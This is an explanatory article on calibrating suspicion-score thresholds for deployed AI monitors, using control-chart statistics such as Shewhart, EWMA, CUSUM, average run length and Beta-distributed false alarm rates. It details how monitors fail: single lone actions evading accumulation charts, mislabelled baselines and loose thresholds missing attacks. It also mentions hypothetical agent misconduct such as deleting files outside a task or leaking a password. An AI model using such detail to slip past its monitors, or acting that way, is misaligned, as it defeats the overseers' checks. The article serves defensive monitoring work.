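# Setting alarm thresholds for deployed AI monitors when the baseline is estimated

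## How an AI monitor resembles a control chart

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system while the system is in use. It gives each case a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score is above a fixed threshold. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also produces more false alarms. A common way to set the threshold is to score a batch of cases believed to be harmless and choose a value that only a small share of them, often 1% or 5%, exceed.

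Factories have faced much the same choice since 1924, when Walter Shewhart proposed the control chart, a graph that separates the ordinary variation of a manufacturing process from signs of trouble. Factories usually set the chart's limits from a limited sample of past production, and industrial statisticians have studied for decades how this affects the chart's behaviour. Their results apply directly to AI monitors to the extent that the monitors resemble control charts.

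### A probe that scores an agent's actions

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a programming task through a series of actions, such as running a command, editing a file or calling an outside service. Suppose an activation probe scores each action before it takes effect, and actions with high scores go to a human reviewer. An activation probe is a small model that reads another model's activations, the internal numbers that model computes while producing its output. Probes need little extra computation because the large model produces the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that score users' prompts to Google's Gemini model for signs of cyber-attack and trigger a countermeasure above a threshold. Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in the product. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026)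 is closer to the coding agent example. It used probes on the activations of GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, to check recorded agent sessions step by step. The probes flagged about three quarters of the 343 steps at which the agent should have called a tool but did not.

Such a monitor can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm about a harmless action, or miss a detection, which means a bad action passes without an alarm. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a text on statistical process control, defines the matching probabilities for a control chart as α, the chance of a signal when only ordinary variation is present, and β, the chance of no signal when something special has happened. In machine learning, α is called the false positive rate, and 1 − β, the detection rate, is called the true positive rate.

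Loosening the threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a monitor replays a coding agent's steps and raises an alarm when the agent loops too much, using percentiles of past runs as thresholds. A strict setting gave no false alarms and caught 11.3% of the failed runs. A looser one caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper recommends the strict setting for automatically resetting the agent and the loose one for alerting an operator.

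### Shewhart's chart and two later ones

A control chart plots one measurement against time. NIST's handbook page *What are Control Charts?* describes a centre line at the process mean and two horizontal control limits, placed so that almost every point falls between them while the process is in control, meaning that chance alone produces the variation. When a point falls outside the limits, staff look for an assignable cause, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of metal.

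Write μ₀ for the in-control mean, σ₀ for the in-control standard deviation, and xᵢ for the i-th measurement. Shewhart's chart raises an alarm when

xᵢ > μ₀ + Kσ₀  or  xᵢ < μ₀ − Kσ₀,

usually with K = 3, the "three-sigma" limits. (If each point is the average of n measurements, σ₀/√n takes the place of σ₀.) For a normal distribution with known mean and standard deviation, the chance that an in-control point lands above the upper limit is 0.00135, and the chance that it lands outside either limit is 0.0027. Nothing in the mathematics singles out that figure. NIST calls the customary risk of about two in a thousand "purely arbitrary" and leaves it to management to decide how many pointless searches it will pay for.

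The figure also depends on the distribution being bell-shaped. If the distribution is skewed, the three-sigma limit can be much too low. In the handbook's example, where counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 0.8, a point exceeds the upper limit by chance with probability 0.009 instead of roughly 0.001.

Shewhart's chart judges each point by itself. It is good at catching large, sudden departures and slow to notice small ones that last. Two later charts carry information forward from point to point. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, plots

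zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁,  with z₀ = μ₀ and 0 < λ ≤ 1,

and, once it has run for a while, raises an alarm when zᵢ leaves the band μ₀ ± Lσ₀√(λ/(2 − λ)). Averaging cancels much of the noise, so the band can be narrow. With λ = 0.2 the plotted value has only a third of the standard deviation of a single measurement. The EWMA chart is good at picking up small or moderate lasting shifts, and λ tunes it: at λ = 1 the past drops out and Shewhart's chart returns.

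The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess over a reference value. For upward shifts it plots

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − kσ₀),  with C₀ = 0,

and raises an alarm when Cᵢ > hσ₀; a mirror-image sum covers downward shifts. While the process is in control each step subtracts kσ₀ on average, which keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. After a rise of 2kσ₀ in the mean, each step adds kσ₀ on average and the sum climbs to the limit. This chart is at its best when the engineer knows roughly how large a lasting shift to expect, according to Does, Goedhart and Woodall (2020), in *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance*.

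A worked example in Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* has sixteen measurements from a process with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest is 2.6, so a three-sigma Shewhart chart never signals. But the last six are all positive (1.2, 0.5, 2.6, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0), and at the sixteenth measurement both the EWMA and the CUSUM raise an alarm. The EWMA (λ = 0.25, L = 3) reaches 1.166 against a limit of 1.134, and the CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) reaches 5.1. According to the calculations in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a Shewhart chart of single measurements takes about 44 points on average to signal a lasting shift of one standard deviation, while a CUSUM or an EWMA takes about 10. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, taking 2.0 points on average compared with 2.6 for the CUSUM.

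### From the chart to the monitor

The formulas take μ₀ and σ₀ as known, but in practice engineers estimate them and divide control charting into two phases. In *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, Jiang and Yang (2026) define Phase I as retrospectively screening data and estimating parameters to establish an in-control reference state, and Phase II as monitoring future observations against that reference. According to Does and colleagues, the traditional Phase I sample consists of 20 to 40 groups of about five units each. In *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties*, Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006) point out that many studies of chart performance treat the parameters as known, although estimating them changes how often a chart raises false alarms.

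An AI monitor goes through the same two phases, usually without the names. Suppose the company behind the coding agent collects 1,000 actions that people have judged harmless, scores them, and picks a threshold that ten of the scores exceed. Those 1,000 scores are the baseline sample. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the general rule for detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training). Given a set C of benign calibration prompts and a permitted false positive rate α, the threshold is

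τ = the empirical (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) for x in C,

and the detector flags a new prompt when s(x) > τ. They use α = 0.05 for comparison with earlier work and α = 0.01 as the stricter setting, nearer to what a deployed system needs.

| Control chart | AI monitor | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plotted measurement | Score | The probe's number for one action |
| Upper control limit | Threshold | The value that 10 of 1,000 benign actions exceed |
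| Process in control | Only ordinary, acceptable behaviour behind the scores | The agent doing permitted work |
| Assignable cause | Attack, misconduct or fault | The agent deleting files outside its task |
| Phase I reference sample | Baseline sample, or calibration data | Scores of the 1,000 benign actions |
| Phase II | Deployment | Scores of the actions taken for customers |
| Search for a cause | Response to the alarm | A reviewer reads the action |

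Unlike a Shewhart chart, the monitor has only an upper limit, because unusually low scores don't need review. Its threshold is also a percentile, whereas Shewhart's limit is a multiple of the standard deviation. Industrial control charts can also use limits defined by a probability, which British statisticians generally prefer, according to NIST. A percentile taken directly from the scores doesn't require assuming a normal distribution, but it depends on the few highest scores in the sample. It also tends to be a looser limit. If the probe's scores were normal, a 1% threshold would be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and benign scores would cross it about seven times as often as they would cross Shewhart's upper limit.

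### A suspicious case and a changed stream

The probe described so far raises one kind of alarm, which flags a single action as suspicious. The reviewer reads the action and allows or blocks it, and the agent carries on. This is Shewhart's rule applied to single scores, and most of what developers call a monitor's threshold is of this kind.

The same scores can also be used to raise an alarm when the stream of actions as a whole has changed. Suppose the average score rises gradually by half a standard deviation over a week, but few actions exceed the threshold. A reviewer would learn little from reading single actions. An engineer would instead check whether the company has updated the model, connected a new tool, taken on customers with a different sort of work, or come under a slow attack. EWMA and CUSUM charts are designed to detect small, sustained shifts like this one.

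Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, build an alarm of this kind for a group of AI agents that talk to one another. They ask every agent the same fixed set of questions at successive points in time, condense the answers into a single number for the whole group, and raise an alarm when that number moves more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its past mean. An alarm shows only that the group's answers have changed. It does not single out an agent or a message, and either ordinary learning or sabotage can trigger it.

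A threshold that suits one kind of alarm may be useless for another. For example, a single action that scores four standard deviations above the mean, with normal behaviour before and after, immediately crosses a three-sigma limit. The same action raises an EWMA with λ = 0.2 from its centre line by 0.8 standard deviations, which is below its long-run limit of 0.98 (for L = 2.938, a standard choice). It raises a CUSUM with k = 0.5 from 0 to 3.5, which is below the threshold of h = 5, and the CUSUM then falls back.

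### Where the analogy is loose

Many AI monitors are meant to catch lone actions like that one. A worn tool keeps producing bad parts until somebody replaces it, so a chart that takes ten points to respond still saves most of the production. But an agent that leaks a password once may do nothing else wrong all year, which leaves no lasting shift for a chart to detect by accumulating evidence. The literature on control charts therefore applies most directly to AI monitoring where it covers single observations, or where the problem with the AI system persists, as with a faulty update.

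The idea of a single in-control process also fits AI monitoring less well. One Montana State University exercise uses measurements of a single gap on five metal clips a day, all made at one machine setting. Traffic to an AI system mixes different kinds of material. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on several kinds of benign material, and at a single threshold the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 1.23% of very long coding prompts, 6.71% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and 11.48% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe's overall false alarm rate is an average over these groups, so it depends on how much of each the traffic contains.

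The label "benign" can also be wrong, because somebody has to judge whether an action was harmless, whereas a gauge measures the gap in a clip. Harmful cyber prompts closely resemble the everyday requests of people who defend networks, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account for some of the poor results on one of their attack sets. Tehabsim and colleagues checked the labels of two harm benchmarks by hand and found that they did not reliably track actionable harm. These errors matter most among the highest-scoring actions in the baseline, where the threshold is set. If five of the ten highest-scoring "benign" actions in the company's sample were really misconduct, only about 0.5% of the truly benign ones would exceed the threshold. The company would then have a stricter false alarm limit than it intended and would miss bad actions as a result. Industrial statisticians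 face a similar problem with outliers in the Phase I sample and use estimators that resist them. Those estimators help less with the extreme tail, because mislabelled attacks and unusual but harmless actions both appear there.

### The inference and its premises

When the company switches the probe on, it reasons that because 1% of benign evaluation cases exceed the threshold τ, 1% of benign deployment cases will too. From a count of ten out of 1,000, it infers a probability, P(S > τ) = 0.01, where S is the score of a benign action that the agent has yet to take. Four premises connect the count to this probability and to the company's reason for wanting it.

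1. The right quantity is under control. The operator's aim is to limit the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, as opposed to, say, the time between false alarms or the share of alarms that turn out to be false.
2. The sample percentile is accurate. The value that 1% of the baseline sample exceeds is also the value that 1% of all benign cases of that kind would exceed.
3. The cases counted are the units that cost. If the baseline counts single actions, then the operator also pays for false alarms action by action, and not by the task or by the whole agent run.
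4. Deployment scores are distributed like baseline scores.

The sentence only requires an accurate percentile and matching distributions to be true. Whether it is useful to the operator depends on the choice of quantity and unit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes a similar division for activation monitors on agents, with separate conditions for the unit by which alarms count against the false alarm budget, whether the calibration sample can certify a threshold at all, and whether calibration and deployment match. It also requires that some threshold within the budget catch a useful share of the bad cases. This last condition lies outside the inference, whose four premises all concern benign cases, so a probe could satisfy all four and still detect nothing.

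## False alarm rate and run length

Industrial engineers usually express a limit on false alarms as a waiting time instead of a false alarm rate, the share of benign cases that trigger an alarm. The run length is the number of cases up to and including the first alarm, and its mean is the average run length (ARL). While a process is in control, the ARL is the average wait for a false alarm, so a longer ARL is better. The ARL and the false alarm rate can be calculated from each other if the threshold is exactly right, but if it is estimated from a sample, both can increase together.

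### When the baseline is known

Suppose the operator knows the distribution of benign scores, so that each benign case exceeds the threshold with a known probability p, and suppose the cases are independent. For the first alarm to fall on case n, the n − 1 cases before it must stay below the threshold and case n must exceed it. The run length N therefore has a geometric distribution:

P(N = n) = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ p.

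All of the first T cases stay below the threshold with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, which gives the chance of a false alarm within T cases:

P(N ≤ T) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

The ARL is the mean of N, which equals the sum of P(N > T) over T = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This gives 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) proves the geometric law and gives the standard deviation as √(1 − p)/p, which is almost as large as the mean when p is small. The median is the smallest T for which (1 − p)ᵀ is at most one half, or roughly 0.69/p when p is small.

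At p = 0.01, the ARL is 100 cases, but the median run length is 69. About 63% of runs end by the hundredth case, 9.6% end within the first ten, and 5% last beyond case 298. So an operator who switches on a correct 1% threshold and gets a false alarm on the sixth case has no reason yet to distrust the threshold.

Benign scores often come in clumps, for example when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly, and then the geometric formula fails. *Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) shows that if each case has a false alarm probability of at most p, the chance of a false alarm within T cases is at most Tp, whatever the dependence between cases. For ten cases at p = 0.01, this bound is 10%, barely above the 9.6% chance for independent cases. Without any assumption about dependence, the average run length (ARL) is only guaranteed to be at least (1 + 1/p)/2, which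 is 50.5 cases at p = 0.01, compared with 100 for independent cases.

### From reviewer capacity to a rate

A monitor with heavy traffic produces its first false alarm almost at once. At 100,000 benign cases a day, a 1% threshold has an average wait of about a minute and a half, and nobody would choose a threshold by that number. The operator cares about the 1,000 false alarms a day that somebody has to read. If the reviewers can handle 50, the permitted rate is

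p = 50 / 100,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

The corresponding ARL is 2,000 cases, or about 29 minutes of traffic.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assume a fixed limit on the share of benign runs that a monitor of AI agents may flag, and look for the monitor and threshold that catch the most harm within that limit. Gao states the problem in the same form. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, because it depends on how common misuse is, and misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in real traffic.

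The share of alarms that are correct depends strongly on the number of attacks. Suppose the probe in the example catches 80% of attacks and raises 50 false alarms a day. With ten attacks a day, 8 of its 58 alarms are correct, or 14%. With a hundred attacks, 80 of 130 are correct, or 62%. The threshold and the false alarm rate are the same in both cases. A benign baseline sample can therefore be used to limit the false alarm rate, but not to predict what share of alarms will be real. The 50 reviews also have to cover the true alarms.

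Benchmarks can use false alarm rates far higher than a review team can handle. Pramod and colleagues' experiments allow false alarms on up to 10% of benign runs, which would mean 10,000 reviews a day at 100,000 benign runs a day. According to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a monitor that OpenAI runs over its own coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months and sent roughly 1,000 to people. That is at most one session in 10,000, and many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system.

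A false alarm budget that is met on average is still exceeded on many days. If false alarms are independent and average 50 a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of about seven and exceeds 50 on 46% of days. To stay within 50 on 95% of days, the operator must aim for an average just under 40, which is a rate of 0.04%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, risk tier and time period, and deciding beforehand whether to slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers when the load exceeds it.

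### When the threshold is an estimate

In practice the operator doesn't know p, and another baseline sample would have given another threshold. Write q for the conditional false alarm rate, the probability that a benign case exceeds the one threshold actually deployed. Once the threshold is in place q is a fixed number, though an unknown one, and for independent cases the run length is geometric with mean 1/q. Before anyone draws the baseline sample, q is random. The run length is then a mixture of geometric distributions, one for each threshold that might have resulted:

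P(N > T) = E[(1 − q)ᵀ],  ARL = E[1/q],

where E is the average over all possible baseline samples. Statisticians call these averages the unconditional performance.

Because 1/q is convex, a fall in q lengthens the wait by more than an equal rise shortens it, so E[1/q] is larger than 1/E[q] whenever q varies. *On the Use of the Expected ARL Metric for Control Charts* (2017) makes this point for Shewhart charts. The ARL of each estimated chart is the reciprocal of its false alarm rate, but the average ARL is not the reciprocal of the average false alarm rate. The paper concludes that the average ARL is a poor target for design.

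Suppose an operator aims for 1%, and the errors of estimation give a rate of 0.4% half the time and 2% the other half.

| | Known threshold, p = 1% | Estimated: q = 0.4% or 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Average false alarm rate | 1% | 1.2% |
| ARL | 100 | 150 |
| Standard deviation of run length | 99.5 | 206 |
| Median run length | 69 | 70 |
| False alarm within 10 cases | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| No false alarm within 300 cases | 4.9% | 15.1% |

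The estimated threshold gives more false alarms overall than the known one, and more of them early, even though its ARL is 50% longer. The ARL is longer because the lax threshold's average wait of 250 cases raises the average more than the strict threshold's wait of 50 lowers it. *Run length distributions and economic design of X̄ charts* reports the same pattern for charts with an unknown process variance, where estimating the variance puts more probability into both tails of the run length distribution.

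Early false alarms increase because the errors raise the average false alarm rate from 1% to 1.2%. If q had varied but its average had stayed at 1%, the chance of an alarm within ten cases would have been slightly below 9.6%, because (1 − q)ᵀ is also convex. The variation in q and the higher average rate occur together when the operator fits a normal distribution to the scores.

### Quesenberry's simulations

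The best-known demonstration is Quesenberry's *On the Sample Size Problem for X̄ and X Shewhart Control Charts* (1992). Textbooks of the time advised that 20 to 30 groups of five measurements were enough to treat estimated limits as the true ones. Quesenberry tested this by simulation. Many times over, he drew a baseline sample from a normal distribution, computed three-sigma limits from it, drew further in-control points until one fell outside the limits, and recorded the run length.

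With a baseline of 30 groups of five, Quesenberry's formula puts the chance of a false signal at any one point at 0.00378, against the intended 0.0027. If run lengths were geometric, the average run length would drop from 370 to about 265. In the simulation it rose to 403, with a standard deviation of 563. A geometric distribution has a standard deviation slightly below its mean, so Quesenberry took the larger simulated value as evidence of many very short runs balanced by a few extremely long ones.

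Charts of single measurements, which are closer to an AI monitor's scores, did worse. For these charts, the standard deviation was estimated from the differences between successive measurements.

| Baseline measurements | ARL | Standard deviation of run length |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,106 | 8,923 |
| 100 | 574 | 1,218 |
| 300 | 428 | 561 |
| 1,000 | 388 | 409 |
| 2,000 | 379 | 398 |
| Known limits | 370 | 370 |

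He advised using at least 300 measurements to limit short runs, and found that a chart needs about 2,000 before it behaves essentially as if its limits were known. The figure of 300 is a judgement about how much distortion is tolerable, since at that size the standard deviation of the run length is still 31% larger than the mean. These figures apply to two-sided three-sigma limits on normal data, so an operator who sets a threshold directly from a percentile of the scores needs a separate calculation.

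Quesenberry attributes the result to dependence between the points. All the later points face the same limits, so if those limits are too tight, every point is more likely to signal. In the two-threshold example, the chance that the first benign case raises an alarm is 1.2%. After 200 cases without an alarm, the chance for the next benign case is 0.46%, because a monitor that has stayed silent probably has the lax threshold. A long initial period without alarms is therefore weak evidence that the operator has set the threshold well. The threshold may be too high, in which case the monitor will also miss attacks.

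### How much a normal fit inflates the rate

For normal scores the average false alarm rate has an exact formula. Suppose the operator computes the mean x̄ and standard deviation s of m benign scores and sets the threshold at x̄ + ks, with k = 2.326 for a nominal 1%. A new benign score X raises an alarm when (X − x̄)/s > k. Both X and x̄ vary, so their difference has variance σ²(1 + 1/m) instead of σ². The denominator s varies as well, which turns the normal distribution into Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Averaged over baseline samples, the false alarm rate is

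E[q] = P(tₘ₋₁ > k / √(1 + 1/m)).

With 30 baseline cases and a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, the average rate is the chance that a t variable with 29 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.289, which is about 1.5%. With a nominal rate of 0.1%, k is 3.090, the cut-off for t is 3.040, and the average rate is about 0.25%.

| Nominal rate | 30 baseline cases | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.01% |
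| 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.14% | 0.103% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.018% | 0.0106% |

The average false alarm rate exceeds the nominal rate by a larger factor when the nominal rate is lower. With 30 cases, the average rate is 1.5 times the nominal one at 1%, 2.5 times at 0.1% and five times at 0.01%. This is partly because an error in s moves the threshold by k times that error, so a more distant threshold moves further. The normal curve also falls proportionally faster further out, so the same movement changes the area beyond the threshold by a larger factor. The operator with 50 reviews a day needs a rate of 0.05%. If that operator fits a normal curve to 30 benign scores, the average rate is about 0.15%, or 150 false alarms a day.

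In a 1952 report of the US National Bureau of Standards, *Effect of Total Sample Size on Level of Significance*, Proschan and Savage made the same correction for control charts that engineers wanted to start with little data. When the limits were estimated from four groups of ten measurements, they found a false signal risk above 1%, compared with 0.26% from the usual three-sigma calculation.

The ARL can be badly misleading when the baseline is very small. With ten baseline cases and an upper limit at x̄ + 3s, the formula gives an average false alarm rate of 0.94%, seven times the nominal 0.135%. The unconditional ARL is nevertheless infinite, though it becomes finite with eleven cases. It is infinite because a few of the possible ten-case baselines overestimate the spread so badly that their limits are almost never crossed, and the resulting waits are too long for the average to converge.

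An operator can remove the average inflation in the false alarm rate by taking the multiplier k from the t distribution. With 30 baseline cases and a 1% target, k becomes 2.462 × √(1 + 1/30) = 2.50 instead of 2.33. The false alarm rate averaged over baseline samples is then exactly 1% if the scores are normal, though suspicion scores often aren't. Any one sample can still give a threshold well above or below the right one.

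### What to use instead of the ARL

An operator who adjusts the threshold to bring the unconditional ARL back to target moves it in the wrong direction. Estimating the baseline has lengthened the average wait for a false alarm, so the operator lowers the threshold, and false alarms become even more frequent. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (Knoth, 2021) gives an example from earlier work on charts that detect a rise in variance. With the unconditional ARL held at 370, a chart based on only ten baseline groups detected a 20% rise in the standard deviation after 13.1 samples on average, while a chart with a known baseline took 22.6. Less baseline data appears to improve detection here only because the limits are tighter, which also produces more early false alarms.

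Teoh, Khoo and colleagues (2016), in *The Exact Run Length Distribution and Design of the Shewhart X̄ Chart*, propose designing charts by the median run length, which better represents a typical run when the shape of the distribution changes. A few very long runs can't distort the median, but it can also fail to reflect early false alarms. In the two-threshold example, it moves only from 69 to 70. Knoth's calculations for one-sided charts show why. Compared with a known baseline, one estimated from a small sample makes false alarms more likely up to roughly the original median run length and less likely after it, so the two distributions agree only near the median.

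Knoth proposes fixing the chance of a false alarm within the period that the chart is meant to cover, for example at 25% within 1,000 points. In one of his designs, estimating the variance from 50 groups of five requires an upper limit only 4.5% higher than with a known variance. Both charts have the same 25% chance of a false alarm in the planned period, but the unconditional ARL rises from about 3,500 to more than 800,000. The higher limit also increases the average time to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation from 38 samples to 85. Among charts that all meet the 25% target, those with smaller baselines still have more false alarms at the very beginning, because the target fixes the probability only at the end of the period.

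Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019), in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection*, also favour a limit on P(N ≤ T), which they point out is the stronger requirement. If the chance of a false alarm within T cases is at most α, the ARL must be at least T(1 − α), but a long ARL does not limit the chance of a false alarm in the early cases. *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* also argues for local limits on the probability of a false alarm, and applies them to a normal mean with an unknown baseline.

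This kind of limit suits an alarm that is expensive to raise even once. Suppose a company checks each day whether its agents' scores have shifted, suspends all the agents if the check fails, and accepts a 5% chance of a needless suspension in 30 days. With independent checks and a known baseline, it needs

p = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/30) = 0.17% per check.

That corresponds to an ARL of 585 days, a figure from which few managers would guess the 5% risk in the first month.

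The probe that flags single actions, by contrast, keeps running after each alarm, so its operator has no special interest in the first one. Bischak and Trietsch (2007), in *The rate of false signals in X-bar control charts with estimated limits*, recommend measuring the rate of false signals over extended use, which fits this case better. For a fixed threshold and stable traffic, that rate settles at q, and multiplying q by the daily number of benign cases gives the review load. Averaging q causes no problem here, because the expected number of false alarms in T cases is T × E[q].

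The disagreement over which measure to use arises only from averaging over baseline samples that the operator never drew. For the single threshold in use, if cases are independent and each has false alarm probability q, the ARL is 1/q, the median run length is about 0.69/q, and the chance of a false alarm within T cases is 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ, so any one of these determines the others. *A nonparametric control chart based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* (2008) prefers the conditional distribution on practical grounds for much the same reason, and reports percentiles of the conditional run length alongside the ARL.

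The ARL remains useful for comparing how quickly different charts detect a real change. Knoth quotes Yashchin's 1985 remark that the ARL is probably meaningful once a process has gone off target but can be highly misleading while it is on target. After a large shift, runs are short and estimating the baseline lengthens them only slightly. In Quesenberry's simulations with 100 baseline measurements, the average time to detect a shift of three standard deviations was 2.1 points, against 2.0 with known limits. Much of the theory on choosing a chart also relies on the ARL. For independent observations with known distributions before and after the change, a CUSUM has the shortest delay, by certain measures of delay, among all procedures with at least the same in-control ARL. Kuhn and colleagues show that for long monitoring periods it is also close to optimal under a limit on the chance of an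 early false alarm. An operator can therefore choose a CUSUM based on ARL theory and still set its alarm limit by the risk of a false alarm in the first month.

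## How far one estimated percentile can be from the truth

The company's second premise is that q, the conditional false alarm rate of the one threshold it has deployed, is close to 1%. Unconditional performance, the average over possible baselines, cannot establish this, because the false alarm rates of thresholds that are much too low and much too high can average out to 1%. For a percentile threshold, a short calculation gives the full distribution of q, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

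### The distribution of the false alarm rate

Suppose the m baseline scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, so that no two are equal, and the company sets the threshold at the r-th largest. For each baseline score, let u be the share of all benign cases that would score higher. A randomly drawn benign case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all benign cases, so u is uniform between 0 and 1. Higher scores have smaller u, so the r-th largest score has the r-th smallest u. Because that score is the threshold, its u is the false alarm rate, q.

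The rate q therefore behaves like the r-th smallest of m uniform random numbers. It exceeds a value t exactly when fewer than r of those numbers fall below t. The count of numbers below t is binomial, which gives

P(q > t) = Σ C(m, j) tʲ (1 − t)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, r − 1.

This is the Beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1, whose density is proportional to qʳ⁻¹(1 − q)ᵐ⁻ʳ. It has the averages

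E[q] = r/(m + 1)  and  E[1/q] = m/(r − 1).

The second is the expected ARL, which is infinite at r = 1, when the threshold is the largest baseline score, because the density of q then stays positive down to zero and the integral of 1/q diverges. When r is a small share of m, the standard deviation of q is roughly its mean divided by √r, so the relative error depends on how many baseline scores lie in the tail. A large sample with a very low target rate can therefore be as unreliable as a small sample with a moderate target rate.

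In a small sample, the average rate depends noticeably on which score the company uses as the threshold. With 200 baseline scores, using the second largest gives an average rate of 2/201, or 1.0%. Using the third largest, so that exactly two scores exceed the threshold, gives 3/201, or 1.5%. With 2,000 scores, moving the threshold down one place raises the average only from 1.00% to 1.05%.

### Two hundred baseline scores, and two thousand

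Take m = 200 and r = 2. The average false alarm rate is on target at 1.0%, and the expected ARL is 200 cases, twice the 100 of a correct 1% threshold. Judged by these two figures, the threshold looks accurate or even a little generous. Yet the chance that the rate is above 1% is

P(q > 0.01) = 0.99²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹⁹ = 0.134 + 0.271 = 0.405.

So about 40% of the baselines the company might draw give a threshold that is too low. One in eleven gives a false-alarm rate above 2%, one in twenty gives a rate above 2.35%, and another one in twenty gives a rate below 0.18%. With 100,000 benign cases a day, the company expects 1,000 false alarms but could easily get anything from 180 to 2,350. The median rate is 0.84%, which gives an ARL of 119, well below the expected 200.

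| Baseline scores | Threshold | Average rate | Expected ARL | Middle 90% of rates | Chance of a rate above 1% | Chance of a rate above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Largest | 0.99% | Infinite | 0.05% to 2.95% | 37% | 13% |
| 200 | 2nd largest | 1.00% | 200 | 0.18% to 2.35% | 40% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10th largest | 1.00% | 111 | 0.54% to 1.57% | 46% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 20th largest | 1.00% | 105 | 0.66% to 1.39% | 47% | Under 0.1% |
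| 10,000 | 100th largest | 1.00% | 101 | 0.84% to 1.17% | 49% | Practically none |

With 2,000 scores and r = 20, the expected ARL is 105 and only one baseline in twenty gives a rate above 1.39%. But the chance of exceeding 1% has risen from 40% to 47%, because the distribution of q becomes narrower and more symmetrical around the target as the baseline grows, with nearly half of it on each side. More data makes any excess smaller, but an operator who also wants an excess to be rare has to move the threshold.

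A monitor whose threshold is too high misses more bad actions. Suppose benign scores are normal and the scores of bad actions have the same spread but a mean three standard deviations higher. A correct 1% threshold catches 75% of the bad actions. When the threshold is estimated from 200 baseline scores, the detection rate runs from 53% to 84% across the middle 90% of estimates. One company could therefore miss about three times as many bad actions as another that uses the same probe and the same procedure.

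The operator who can review only 50 false alarms a day needs a false alarm rate of 0.05%, which gives r = 1 even with 2,000 baseline scores. Averaged over possible baselines, the threshold produces 50 false alarms a day, as intended, but one baseline in twenty gives more than 150 and another one in twenty gives fewer than three. This operator would need 40,000 scores to match the relative accuracy of the 1% threshold with 2,000.

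The company cannot find out whether q is 0.2% or 2% by rechecking the same baseline. It chose the threshold to make exactly two of the 200 scores reach it, so the fact that 1% of benign evaluation cases do so is not evidence about q.

Fresh benign cases provide evidence about a threshold, but a small number of them provide little. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the distribution of the error rate on a fresh test set. The number of errors is binomial for a fixed threshold. Over all the baselines that might have set the threshold, it is Beta-binomial, which is more spread out. If the company scores 200 fresh benign cases, a correct threshold produces five or more alarms about 5% of the time. A check that flags a threshold at five or more alarms would miss about half of the thresholds with a rate of 2.35%.

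### What the control-chart studies found

Control-chart researchers long judged baseline sizes by average performance, as Quesenberry did when he advised 300 single measurements. In 2015, Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues studied how much charts differ between practitioners who follow the same instructions with different historical data. They call this practitioner-to-practitioner variation and measure it by the standard deviation of the conditional ARL across baselines. They found that limiting this variation in Shewhart charts, whether for group means or single measurements, takes far more data than earlier advice recommended. They concluded that "no realistic phase I sample size is sufficient" for confidence that a chart's ARL is close to the intended one.

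Percentile thresholds do no better by this measure. For an intended ARL of 100 cases, the standard deviation of the ARL is infinite with 200 baseline scores (r = 2) and about 25 cases with 2,000 scores. Reducing it to 10 cases takes about 10,000 scores.

Epprecht and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2015 for charts that detect a rise in a process's standard deviation. They asked how many baseline groups are needed to keep the conditional false alarm rate within a tolerated limit with a stated high probability. The answer was several hundred or several thousand, depending on the estimator, according to Goedhart, da Silva and colleagues (2017) in *Shewhart control charts for dispersion adjusted for parameter estimation*. Earlier work based on averages had recommended about 75 groups of five. The total sample required is often several thousand measurements instead of several hundred,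 according to Does and colleagues.

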